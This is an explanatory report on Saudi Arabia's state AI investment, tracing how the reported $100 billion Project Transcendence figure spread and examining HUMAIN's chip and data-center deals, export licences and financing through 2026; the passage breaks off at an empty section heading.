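# Saudi Arabia's state AI investment: Project Transcendence and the HUMAIN chip deals

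## The 2024 report of a $100 billion Saudi AI plan

Saudi Arabia's government sees artificial intelligence as one of the industries that could help the country depend less on oil. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that the kingdom was planning a state-backed AI venture called Project Transcendence, worth up to $100 billion. Six months later, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, HUMAIN, which later announced chip and data-center deals with American firms. Some later accounts treat Project Transcendence and HUMAIN as one program with one budget, but there is little evidence for that or for the $100 billion figure.

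### The fund, the oil plan and some terms

The sovereign wealth fund is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which the state owns and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. A May 2025 Bloomberg article, published by Gulf News as *Saudi Arabia launches new AI firm ahead of Trump’s visit*, put the fund at $925 billion. That figure covers everything the PIF holds, so it is a poor guide to how much cash the fund could put into chips. One of the fund's main methods is to found companies, and it reported 103 of them since 2017 in *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025).

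The PIF's domestic investing serves Vision 2030, the crown prince's plan to develop sources of income other than oil. The Saudi communications and technology ministry, MCIT (2023), describes the intended future as one of "economic diversification". AI fits the plan because data centers need a great deal of electricity and some land, and the Gulf has cheap supplies of both. *Saudi Arabia plans $100 billion AI powerhouse to rival UAE tech hub*, the Bloomberg report by Nair, Martin and Ludlow, gave the official goal as a place among the top 15 countries in AI. The kingdom would spend the rest of the decade adopting the technology at home and start exporting it from 2030.

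Much of the money in such a plan must go to accelerators, chips specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processors (GPUs) or Amazon's Trainium. Accelerators and the servers and buildings that house them count as capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets in a given period. The period matters when comparing a government plan with company spending, because the hyperscalers, the American companies with the largest data-center fleets, report capex quarterly, while a government plan can give a total without dates.

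Announced sums also differ in how firmly they bind anyone. A ceiling is a figure announced as "up to" or "as much as", and spending far less does not break a promise. A commitment is money or equipment that a signed contract obliges a party to provide, and a disbursement is money that has changed hands. Researchers have trouble distinguishing these even in countries with open procurement records. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), tried to add up European public spending on AI and found that long-term purchasing agreements typically state a maximum contract value rather than what the government went on to spend.

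### What Bloomberg reported

The article by Nair and colleagues appeared in the first week of November 2024. It cited "people familiar with the matter" who asked for anonymity because the plans were not yet public. They described a state-backed entity that would invest in data centers, startups and other AI infrastructure, recruit talent to the kingdom and encourage technology companies to put resources there. The entity would have backing of "as much as $100 billion".

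Later in the article, the same people said the investment could "ultimately" be $50 billion to $100 billion, so the headline figure is the top of a range. The article includes no timeline for the spending. The venture was to team up with large, established technology companies, with the Saudis offering "help with infrastructure and capital", and it is unclear whether the total includes the partners' money.

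The sources likened the project's structure to that of Alat, a PIF company for electronics and advanced manufacturing. The crown prince chairs Alat, which looks for large international companies to invest alongside it. According to the sources, Saudi officials had told others that they envisioned a national champion at least as big as G42, Abu Dhabi's technology conglomerate. One person added that the project might eventually include several government bodies. The Saudi government did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

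The journalists also noted, as a reason for caution, that Neom, the crown prince's trillion-dollar development project, was facing cutbacks as the kingdom projected years of budget deficits. A longer version of the story, Bloomberg's *Saudis Plan $100 Billion AI Powerhouse to Rival UAE Tech Hub*, reported that Finance Minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan spoke of recalibrating some Vision 2030 plans to keep the economy from overheating.

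There is a little corroboration for Bloomberg's report. According to Middle East AI News' *Saudi government plans $100 billion AI and data infrastructure group*, rumors of a new PIF company for AI, on the scale of Alat and with access to $100 billion, had circulated the week before at the Future Investment Initiative, a Riyadh investment conference. But the article added that "no such announcement has yet been made", and the rumors may well have started with the same people who talked to Bloomberg. *Saudi Arabia plans $100bn AI and data entity* (2024), in the trade publication MEED, attributed the project and its size to Bloomberg. The $100 billion was a ceiling, and no official had stated it on the record.

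### The other sums in circulation

Alat had its own $100 billion plan, which has caused some confusion. When the crown prince launched the company on February 1, 2024, PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches 'Alat'* (2024) presented it as a national champion for "sustainable technology manufacturing". Later that month, Alat (2024) stated that it "will invest US$100 billion by 2030". This is firmer than anything about Project Transcendence, because a named company stated a sum and a date, but it is still a statement of intent. One of Alat's first deals was a robot-building hub in Riyadh with the Japanese group SoftBank, in which Al-Monitor (2024) reported that the two partners would invest "up to $150 million". Even if Alat paid that full amount itself, it would be 0.15% of the $100 billion. Most of Alat's declared business is manufacturing. *Building an AI Oasis*, an article from the education company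 DeepLearning.AI, nevertheless reported, citing the New York Times, that the kingdom "has allocated $100 billion to invest in AI and other technologies", referring to Alat.

One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the PIF and Google were planning to invest between $5 billion and $10 billion in their hub near Dammam, on the Gulf coast. The PIF and Google Cloud had signed a partnership, subject to regulatory approvals, but their official announcement of October 2024 contains no investment figure. The announcement does include a figure of $71 billion, which is an estimate of what the hub might add to Saudi GDP over eight years. It comes from preliminary research that Google Cloud commissioned from a consultancy, Access Partnership.

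In March 2024, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the PIF was in early talks with Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, on a joint AI fund that "may grow to as large as $40 billion in commitments". The PIF would be among the investors, so not all of the $40 billion would have been Saudi money. MEED reported in November that the government had launched no such fund at its AI summit in Riyadh in September. No account from 2024 reports a signed agreement with Andreessen Horowitz.

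Groq's $1.5 billion is the smallest of these sums and the most definite, because it had a recipient, a purpose and a timetable. Groq is a Californian company whose chips run trained AI models, a stage of computing called inference. On February 10, 2025, at the Saudi technology conference LEAP, it announced that it had "secured a $1.5 billion commitment" from the kingdom (Groq, *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy*, 2025). Groq told Reuters that it would receive the funds over the course of 2025 to expand an existing data center in Dammam, and that it already held the US export licenses for the chips (Reuters, *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia*, 2025).

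It is harder to tell how much of the money arrived that year. The research firm Sacra reports in *Groq* that Groq told investors to expect more than $500 million of revenue for 2025, down from an earlier projection of more than $2 billion. Groq blamed a shortage of data-center capacity that pushed some revenue into 2026. If Groq books the Saudi money as revenue, a large part of the $1.5 billion may have been delayed beyond 2025. But the revenue figure would not include advance payments, so it doesn't show how much cash the Saudi side paid.

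Adding the upper figures for Project Transcendence, Alat, the Google hub, the Andreessen Horowitz fund and Groq gives $251.5 billion, a total that nobody proposed. Several of the items overlap:

- Bloomberg's sources thought the Google hub might be the starting point for Project Transcendence, in which case its $5 billion to $10 billion could sit inside the $50 billion to $100 billion.
- The Groq money is part of the $14.9 billion in AI investments that MCIT (2025) announced at LEAP. The ministry listed it as an investment by Groq and Aramco Digital, the technology subsidiary of the state oil company Aramco.
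- Aramco later agreed to merge its AI assets into HUMAIN, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*. Those assets include the Groq data center, so the same $1.5 billion can turn up again under HUMAIN's name.

Alat and the Andreessen Horowitz fund appear to be separate ventures, but both would have drawn on money from the PIF. If the PIF alone had fully financed Alat and Project Transcendence, it would have spent $200 billion, more than a fifth of its total value in 2025.

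### How a plan became an announcement

Within months, writers were describing the plan as already decided. The Moroccan site 7News wrote that Saudi Arabia "has announced plans to invest a staggering $100 billion". The most influential version is probably the one in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), because researchers and officials use the AI Index as a reference work. The timeline of major events in its policy chapter includes an entry for Project Transcendence, dated November 8, 2024. The entry cites Telecom Review, a trade magazine, rather than Bloomberg, and omits nearly every qualification in the original report.

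| | Nair and colleagues, November 2024 | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Saudi Arabia "is planning" it, according to anonymous sources | Saudi Arabia "announced" it |
| Size | "as much as $100 billion"; eventually perhaps $50 billion to $100 billion | "a $100 billion AI initiative" |
| Who runs it | A "state-backed entity", possibly with several government bodies | "Spearheaded by the Public Investment Fund" |
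| Google hub | "may serve as the starting point" | The project "includes a partnership with Alphabet" |
| The $5 billion to $10 billion | For a hub whose work would include Arabic-language models | "to develop Arabic-language AI models" |

The chapter's opening highlights list the project with a Canadian budget package and a Chinese semiconductor fund as examples of governments investing in AI infrastructure. The online summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), is even firmer, saying that the project "includes a $100 billion investment in AI". For the same timeline's entry on MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, the Stanford team cited Bloomberg directly and described the $100 billion as a "target". The careless wording on Saudi Arabia may therefore have come from the second-hand source.

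Bloomberg itself later appears to have treated the plan as announced. Its article of May 12, 2025, as carried by Gulf News, says the kingdom had "announced initiatives such as a $100 billion AI project". The sentence does not name the project, but it most likely refers to Project Transcendence, which no Saudi announcement had confirmed by then. A blog post by Innovaccer, a health-software vendor, went further, with a section headed "A Year into Project Transcendence", which implies that the program had been running for a year.

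The policy chapter of the 2026 AI Index includes neither Project Transcendence nor the $100 billion figure. Its new timeline covers events of 2025, so the absence of an item from 2024 is not a retraction. HUMAIN's launch is also missing. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI counted about $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024. If Saudi Arabia actually spent $100 billion, that would be nearly five times as much.

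### Whether HUMAIN is Project Transcendence

No official Saudi source is known to have used the project's name. It does not appear in the PIF release that launched HUMAIN on May 12, 2025, and web searches for it turn up news reports, vendors' blogs and the AI Index, but no pages from the PIF or the Saudi Press Agency. This is weaker evidence against the reported plan than it would otherwise be, because Middle East AI News described "Project Transcendence" as a code name, and organizations commonly drop code names when they launch a project.

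HUMAIN closely resembles the reported plan. Like Alat, it belongs to the PIF and has the crown prince as chairman. Its remit covers data centers, cloud computing and Arabic-language models. According to the release, it will also streamline "various data center initiatives", which recalls the anonymous remark about several government bodies. Its staff reportedly came from Aramco Digital, the government's data and AI authority, and Neom's technology arm. Middle East AI News, which had passed on the conference rumors, called the launch "long-awaited" in *Saudi Arabia creates future AI powerhouse called Humain*, but did not mention the earlier name.

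Shapiro (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Launches Humain, New State AI Company Ahead of Trump Visit*, wrote that HUMAIN "appears to have evolved from" Project Transcendence. She produced the article with help from ChatGPT and gave no source for the inference, so it adds little evidence beyond the resemblance between the two. She also noted that the PIF had set up an operating company, where a standalone investment fund might have been expected. The difference is not sharp, since the PIF says HUMAIN will "operate and invest".

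HUMAIN probably grew out of all or part of the plan that Bloomberg's sources described, but nothing shows that it received the $100 billion. OODA Loop's brief of the Financial Times's coverage, *Saudi Arabia launches AI venture Humain ahead of Donald Trump visit*, gives no figure more specific than "multibillion-dollar", and the official launch statement did not disclose how much HUMAIN would invest.

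## HUMAIN's launch and its 2025 deals with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced HUMAIN on May 12, 2025, a day before President Donald Trump arrived in Riyadh. On May 13, Nvidia, AMD and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, each announced a partnership with the new company. All three announced further plans on November 19, during the crown prince's visit to Washington. Only two of the six announcements included a price, and the companies did not disclose how much of the money in either deal would be Saudi.

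### The company and its capacity targets

Tareq Amin, a former Aramco executive, is HUMAIN's chief executive. According to the PIF, the company was to procure hardware and serve industries such as energy, health care, manufacturing and finance, in addition to its work on data centers and Arabic language models. Semafor's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* reported that by 2026 the PIF controlled the company together with Aramco.

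In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain three*, Kahn (2025) expected HUMAIN to have its biggest impact by building data centers and leasing them to hyperscalers and AI companies. The Saudis believe that their energy resources and easy permitting will let them serve AI software for 30% less than in the US. Foreign companies also need computing capacity in Saudi Arabia because the law requires personal and financial data to stay in the country, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia will supply advanced chips for Saudi Arabia’s Humain AI project*.

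In the week of the launch, Amin gave a target of 1.9 GW of data-center capacity by 2030. Two weeks later he told the Financial Times that HUMAIN would reach 6.6 GW by 2034. Later versions of that second target are slightly lower or vaguer. In September 2026, Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment as the kingdom reins in fiscal* (2026) gave it as "over 6 GW", and HUMAIN said it was still on schedule despite the war between the US and Iran. The first site in the plan was to have 50 MW, so the 2030 target equals 38 sites of that size.

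It isn't always clear whose targets these are. At an AMD event in June 2025, Amin gave 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034 as goals for HUMAIN's joint venture with AMD, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* (2025). Taken literally, that would leave almost no room in HUMAIN's plan for Nvidia's chips. Most likely these were targets for all of HUMAIN rather than the joint venture alone, since AMD's own figure in November was only 1 GW by 2030.

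### Where the $77 billion comes from

Writers often quote $77 billion as the cost of HUMAIN's build-out. The figure comes from the same Financial Times interview with Amin, which several outlets summarized on May 28 and 29, 2025, with small differences:

- Kumar (2025), in *Humain to bankroll AI startups with $10bn fund*, gave the two capacity targets and wrote that "this would cost $77 billion at current prices".
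- EnterpriseAM put the build-out at "around" that sum.
- Semafor's *Saudi’s AI company HUMAIN plans $10B venture fund* (2025) had data-center capacity worth "as much as $77 billion".
- Arab News' *PIF’s HUMAIN to launch $10bn AI fund in global tech push* (2025) called it the estimated cost of "the overall project".

The $77 billion appears to cover all 6.6 GW, or about $11.7 billion per gigawatt, which looks low. HUMAIN's deal with AMD allows for up to $20 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate 6.6 GW would cost $132 billion. If the $77 billion covered only the first 1.9 GW, the cost would be about $40 billion per gigawatt, twice the AMD ceiling. None of the four summaries breaks the figure down. Amin may have left some of the chips out of it, perhaps because he expected tenants to supply their own.

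The $77 billion was Amin's estimate, at 2025 prices, of the cost of construction through 2034. The PIF had not approved it as a budget. Amin did not expect to raise all of the money in Saudi Arabia, and he told the newspaper that he wanted an American technology company to take a stake in the data-center business.

### Nvidia: from 500 megawatts to 600,000 chips

In the May announcement, Nvidia (2025) described HUMAIN as "making a major investment" in data centers with "a projected capacity of up to 500 megawatts". HUMAIN would equip them with "several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs over five years, starting with a supercomputer containing 18,000 Blackwell-generation GB300s. The wording presents HUMAIN as the investor and Nvidia as the supplier, but the announcement does not include a price.

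In a second release that day, Nvidia (2025) listed up to 5,000 more Blackwell GPUs for the Saudi Data and AI Authority. The authority is a government agency, so its chips do not count toward HUMAIN's total.

In an interview with Arab News, Amin said he expected 18,000 chips to fill the first 50 MW and 180,000 to fill 500 MW. That is fewer than the "several hundred thousand" described for the project. Nvidia may have expected later chips to need less power each, or one of the two descriptions may have been imprecise.

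The November plan was much bigger. HUMAIN (2025) announced that it would deploy "up to 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs" over three years, some of them in the US, where it previously had no data centers. Its US partner would be Global AI, an American infrastructure company. HUMAIN did not give a price. It also did not say how many of the chips would go to each country, so the Saudi share of the 600,000 is unknown.

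Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* treated the 600,000 figure as a revision of the May plan, so the "several hundred thousand" in that plan should not be added to it. The article also ranked the project among the largest "committed" build-outs in the world, which is too strong because HUMAIN had only announced a plan for up to 600,000 GPUs. At Amin's ratio of chips to power, that many GPUs would need about 1.7 GW, nearly all of HUMAIN's 2030 target, and HUMAIN would have to install them by late 2028. The US government had just cleared HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, according to AFP's *Saudi AI firm Humain inks Nvidia deal as US allows chip sales* (2025). That is about 6% of the planned number.

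On the same day, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would develop a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN. The data center would run on Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). HUMAIN identified xAI as its partner for the 18,000 GB300s it had already announced in May, so the project was not a separate source of demand for chips.

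### AMD: up to $10 billion, then a joint venture

AMD's May announcement is the only one of the six that includes both an investment figure and a capacity. According to AMD (2025), "the parties will invest up to $10B" to deploy 500 MW over five years in a network of computing centers from Saudi Arabia to the US. HUMAIN would handle the data centers, power supply and fiber-optic links, while AMD would provide chips and software.

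The $10 billion and 500 MW figures are both ceilings. The main text of the release gives a flat 500 MW, but the legal caution at the end refers to plans for "up to 500 megawatts". AMD also expected "multi-exaflop capacity" by early 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, but AMD did not specify the numerical precision. The same chip can do many more calculations per second at low precision than at high precision, so the target gives little idea of how many chips would be running.

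How AMD would contribute to the $10 billion is also unclear. The Decoder noted at the time that AMD might be taking a financial stake or might only be a supplier. If HUMAIN buys the chips, most of the money is Saudi and AMD's part of it is revenue. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, spoke of "our investment with HUMAIN". *Nvidia, AWS and AMD announce Humain AI partnerships on Trump's Saudi visit* (Combs, 2025) reported this as the company's investment "in Humain", which suggests that AMD was buying a share of the Saudi company, but nothing in AMD's release supports that.

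In November, AMD (2025) announced plans for a joint venture with HUMAIN and Cisco, the American networking equipment maker. All three would be founding investors, with AMD and Cisco as exclusive technology partners. The venture would start operating in 2026 and deploy up to 1 GW by 2030, beginning with 100 MW in Saudi Arabia using AMD's MI450 GPUs. This time the companies did not state a price or ownership shares.

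AMD presented the venture as a deepening of the May collaboration, so the 1 GW probably includes the original 500 MW. The larger capacity does not imply that the $10 billion doubled too. The companies described only the first 100 MW, a tenth of the headline capacity, as a definite phase.

### Amazon: the "AI Zone"

HUMAIN and AWS announced "plans to invest $5 billion-plus" in what they called an AI Zone. According to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption*, the joint investment would cover AI infrastructure, AWS services, and training and talent development. It is therefore not purely a chip deal, and some of the money may not be spent on buildings or servers. Amazon did not say how the partners would split the investment, how many chips it would include, or when they would spend the money.

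Amazon was already investing a similar sum, $5.3 billion, in a Saudi cloud region, a group of data centers for AWS's general cloud business that is due to open in 2026. Amazon described the AI Zone as additional to that project. The $5.3 billion is Amazon's own investment and is separate from HUMAIN's budget.

In November, Amazon announced plans with HUMAIN to "provide, deploy and manage up to 150,000 AI accelerators" at the AI Zone in Riyadh. It repeated the May plan of more than $5 billion but gave no new figure. Dividing $5 billion by 150,000 gives about $33,000 per accelerator, with nothing left for buildings, services or training. The full 150,000 may therefore cost well over $5 billion, which the phrase "more than" allows, or the money may cover far fewer.

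Amazon listed both Nvidia GB300s and its own Trainium chips among the 150,000 accelerators, but many reports have described them all as Nvidia chips. Kahn, for example, wrote of a deal to put "150,000 of Nvidia's chips" in Riyadh. HUMAIN had already made this error in its own release that day, writing that AWS would deploy "up to 150,000 NVIDIA GPUs". Amazon's account is more reliable, since AWS will provide and run the machines, and HUMAIN's release was about its partnership with Nvidia. Neither company has said how many of the accelerators would be Trainium, so it is impossible to tell how much of the AI Zone falls within the 600,000 Nvidia GPUs.

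### Why the sums do not add up to a total

| Announcement | Quantity and period | Who invests | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, May 2025 | Up to 500 MW and "several hundred thousand" GPUs over five years | HUMAIN | None |
| Nvidia, November 2025 | Up to 600,000 GPUs over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the US | Not stated | None |
| AMD, May 2025 | 500 MW over five years, in Saudi Arabia and the US | HUMAIN and AMD, shares not stated | Up to $10 billion |
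| AMD and Cisco, November 2025 | Up to 1 GW by 2030, starting with 100 MW | HUMAIN, AMD and Cisco, shares not stated | None |
| Amazon, May 2025 | An AI Zone, with no capacity or end date | HUMAIN and AWS, shares not stated | More than $5 billion |
| Amazon, November 2025 | Up to 150,000 accelerators, with no end date | Refers to the May plan | No new price |

The AMD and Amazon figures can't be meaningfully added to give a $15 billion total, because AMD's is a maximum and Amazon's is a minimum. The sum would also mix Saudi with American money and data centers with training courses, and it would leave out Nvidia, probably the largest supplier of the three.

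HUMAIN's own total was higher. By late May 2025 it had signed $23 billion in deals with American companies including Nvidia, AMD, AWS and the chip designer Qualcomm, according to Kumar. Arab News put the Qualcomm deal at $2 billion. If HUMAIN used that figure and counted AMD at $10 billion and AWS at $5 billion, about $6 billion would remain for Nvidia and any other partners. This breakdown is a guess, and Nvidia has not confirmed any such price. Amin's $77 billion estimate for the build-out already covers the chips and data centers in these deals, so adding the $23 billion would count them twice.

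The capacity figures are no easier to add up. Nvidia's 500 MW, AMD's 500 MW, the AMD and Cisco venture's 1 GW, xAI's 500 MW and the 200 MW that Kahn reported for Qualcomm come to 2.7 GW, well above HUMAIN's 2030 target of 1.9 GW. If the first AMD deal is part of the joint venture and the xAI site is part of the Nvidia deal, the total falls to 1.7 GW. That is close to the target, but it leaves out the AI Zone, whose capacity nobody has stated, and predates the expansion to 600,000 Nvidia chips. Some of the AMD and Nvidia capacity would also be in the US.

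Three unrelated plans from May 2025 share the figure of $10 billion, which adds to the confusion. The first is the AMD deal, where $10 billion is the ceiling. The second is HUMAIN Ventures, a startup fund that Amin described to the Financial Times. The third is the PIF's AI hub with Google, for which Google Cloud (2025) announced "a $10 billion joint investment" with the PIF, the top of the range that Bloomberg's anonymous source had given in 2024. HUMAIN was to help launch the hub, but the investors were Google Cloud and the PIF.

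### The $80 billion that was not for HUMAIN

The same week, DeepLearning.AI's article *U.S. to Supply Middle Eastern AI Hubs* wrongly reported that Google, IBM, Oracle, Qualcomm, Salesforce and others had announced "a combined $80 billion investment in Humain". This is the largest false figure linked to HUMAIN, and it would have exceeded Amin's estimate for the entire build-out.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia gives a different account. It names Google, DataVolt, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber as "committing to invest $80 billion in cutting-edge transformative technologies in both countries", and does not mention HUMAIN, IBM or Qualcomm. One of the investors, DataVolt, is a Saudi company.

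The fact sheet doesn't break down the $80 billion, and neither does Fortune's *Trump, MBS tout 1 trillion dollar pledge as details remain elusive* (2025), which repeated the list of companies. Other announcements from that week account for some of it, if the White House was counting the same projects. Oracle (2025) promised to invest $14 billion in Saudi Arabia over ten years, which Combs described as not connected with HUMAIN. The Google hub and the AMD deal could add $10 billion each, but both figures include whatever the Saudi partners pay. Those two are the only identifiable parts of the $80 billion that involve HUMAIN, and together they make up at most a quarter of it.

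The fact sheet separately listed a plan by DataVolt, a Saudi company, to spend $20 billion on AI data centers and energy projects in the US. The White House did not make clear whether this was part of the $80 billion. Even if DataVolt spends the full amount, the investment would add no computing capacity in Saudi Arabia.

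## What was licensed, paid for and built by December 2026

In September 2026, almost 16 months after its launch, HUMAIN opened an Nvidia-based cloud service with 1.1 MW of capacity. Its May 2025 plan with Nvidia was for up to 500 MW. HUMAIN was also running AMD machines, but most of the capacity it had announced was still under construction, out to tender or waiting for final agreements. The US government had licensed only a small part of the planned chips, and the new money HUMAIN had raised would pay for only a small part of its 2030 target.

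### US export licenses

Saudi buyers of advanced AI chips have needed an American license since late 2023. The US Commerce Department sorts countries into lettered groups for export control. In October 2023 it extended the license requirement to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that is not also in the more trusted groups A:5 or A:6. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) listed Saudi Arabia among the affected countries.

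In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into several tiers and was to take effect on May 15. On May 13, the day of HUMAIN's first deals with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). This spared Saudi Arabia new restrictions, but HUMAIN still needed licenses.

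On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized chip purchases by HUMAIN and by G42, the Abu Dhabi company that Saudi officials had reportedly taken as their benchmark. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", but it is not entirely clear whether that limit applies to each company or to both combined. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that each company could buy 35,000.

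The approval allowed HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 chips, but the announcement doesn't show how many it bought. At the ratio Amin gave in 2025, 18,000 chips to 50 MW, the full 35,000 would need about 97 MW. GMT8 Press' *The United States has authorized the export of advanced American semiconductor products* (2025) estimates that they would cost about $1 billion. HUMAIN also had to meet security and reporting requirements, which officials were still discussing with the company when they announced the approval.

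The UAE got much better terms in 2026. On July 10 the Commerce Department moved it to group A:5 and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a license, according to *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls. Entities are approved individually, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), so the exemption does not cover everyone in the country. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, named G42, Amazon and xAI among the approved companies. Amazon and xAI are HUMAIN's partners, and they can now bring chips into the UAE more easily than into Saudi Arabia.

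No other Middle Eastern state has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). The Commerce Department justified it partly by citing the UAE's support for the US in the war with Iran. G42's exemption lasts only until 2027 unless the company changes its structure. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, that HUMAIN was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington.

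The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the Biden rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new regulation restores the older license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia thus ended 2026 under much the same requirement as in 2023.

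The regulation also adds a new license requirement for suppliers that know a data center will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This could affect HUMAIN's plans to export computing. The requirement depends on the customer, so running a Chinese model for a Saudi company should not trigger it. This matters for Aramco, which has spoken openly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek (Fortune, 2025).

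### Aramco's 49% stake

The largest known payment into HUMAIN comes from Aramco, which agreed in October 2025 to take a stake and completed the deal on November 1, 2026 (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026). Aramco now holds 49% and the PIF 51%. According to the owners' press release, reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), Aramco is paying HUMAIN about $2.6 billion over 2026. The cash therefore goes to HUMAIN, which can spend it on data centers, and not to the PIF as a seller. The release gives no exact payment dates, so some of the money may still have been outstanding in early December.

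It is tempting to divide $2.6 billion by 0.49 and conclude that HUMAIN is worth $5.3 billion. But Aramco also contributed "AI, compute, and digital assets", and the owners did not disclose what these were worth. If Aramco paid a fair price for new shares, HUMAIN's value after the deal would be

(cash + value of Aramco's assets) ÷ 0.49.

Every $1 billion of assets would add about $2 billion to the implied valuation. If the assets were worth as much as the cash, HUMAIN would be worth $10.6 billion. The PIF also contributed assets in the same transaction, which makes the terms even harder to reconstruct. The state controls both owners, so they may not have bargained as an outside investor would. The $5.3 billion is at most a lower bound on the valuation the two owners used.

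### Loans, a new fund and a planned listing

On November 9, 2026, HUMAIN and the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, announced two financing agreements. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) described them as "worth" SAR 2.5 billion ($667 million). TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) used the more careful "up to". HUMAIN may borrow less than the full amount, and it will have to repay what it borrows.

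More than half of the money from the two loans is for electrical infrastructure. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), one loan of up to $293 million will pay for GPUs with a power demand of about 25 MW. The other, of up to $373 million, will pay for substations, transmission lines and grid connections for up to 1 GW of future capacity. The company interprets this split as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. The split may also just reflect the order of construction, since a large site needs its grid connection before it can run any servers.

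The loans follow a non-binding framework that HUMAIN and Infra signed at Davos in January 2026, for up to $1.2 billion toward 250 MW of data centers. Within ten months, they had signed agreements for a little over half of that sum.

Citing a Bloomberg report, Hancock wrote in September 2026 that HUMAIN was looking for Saudi and foreign investors for a $2.5 billion fund to build data centers. This fund is separate from the company's planned $10 billion startup fund. Amin has also started to assemble a team for a stock market listing, which he hopes to complete in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029.

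The PIF has paid for most of HUMAIN's growth so far, but Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the fund "has been explicit that portfolio companies must reduce their draw on the sovereign". He thinks a listing would give HUMAIN permanent capital and audited disclosure, which would make its borrowing cheaper. The drawback is that by 2029 the company would be in the middle of construction, "with most of its capex still ahead of it".

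The financing HUMAIN secured in 2026 did less to reduce its dependence on the state. Aramco's cash and Infra's loans reduce the burden on the PIF, but they come from other parts of the Saudi public sector. Only the fund and the listing would bring in substantial private money, and neither had been completed when Hancock wrote.

### What is running

In 2025 Amin said that HUMAIN's first data centers, in Riyadh and Dammam, would open in the second quarter of 2026 with an initial capacity of up to 100 MW each, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. The 1.1 MW Nvidia service opened two months after that quarter ended. Ismail (2026) reported in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* that HUMAIN planned to expand the service to 35.1 MW by 2027.

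HUMAIN later planned to run about 6,000 GPUs of the same type on 14 MW. At that ratio, 1.1 MW would power roughly 470 GPUs, under 3% of the 18,000 that Nvidia announced in May 2025 as the first phase.

HUMAIN says customers were using more than 90% of the cluster. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce is one of the cluster's first users. A few large customers can fill a cluster this small, so the usage figure is weak evidence of enough demand for a build-out of several gigawatts. Middle East AI News took it as confirmation that demand exceeds supply.

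The AMD systems were also late. AMD had promised "multi-exaflop capacity" by early 2026, but it did not announce that the first machines were live and serving customers until August 31 (AMD, 2026). They use AMD's MI355X GPUs and Cisco's networking equipment. AMD did not disclose the number of machines, their power demand or their computing speed, so it is unclear whether HUMAIN reached the original target or only started work on it.

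HUMAIN has also received 1,024 accelerators from Qualcomm for a data center meant to reach 200 MW in 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*. Even if each needed about 2.8 kilowatts, as much as Amin allowed for an Nvidia GB300, together they would use less than 3 MW. Adobe is to be the first customer.

Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data-center capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official data that Hancock cited. That figure covers the whole country and predates HUMAIN's Nvidia and AMD launches, so it is a poor measure of what the company has built.

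### What is under construction or planned

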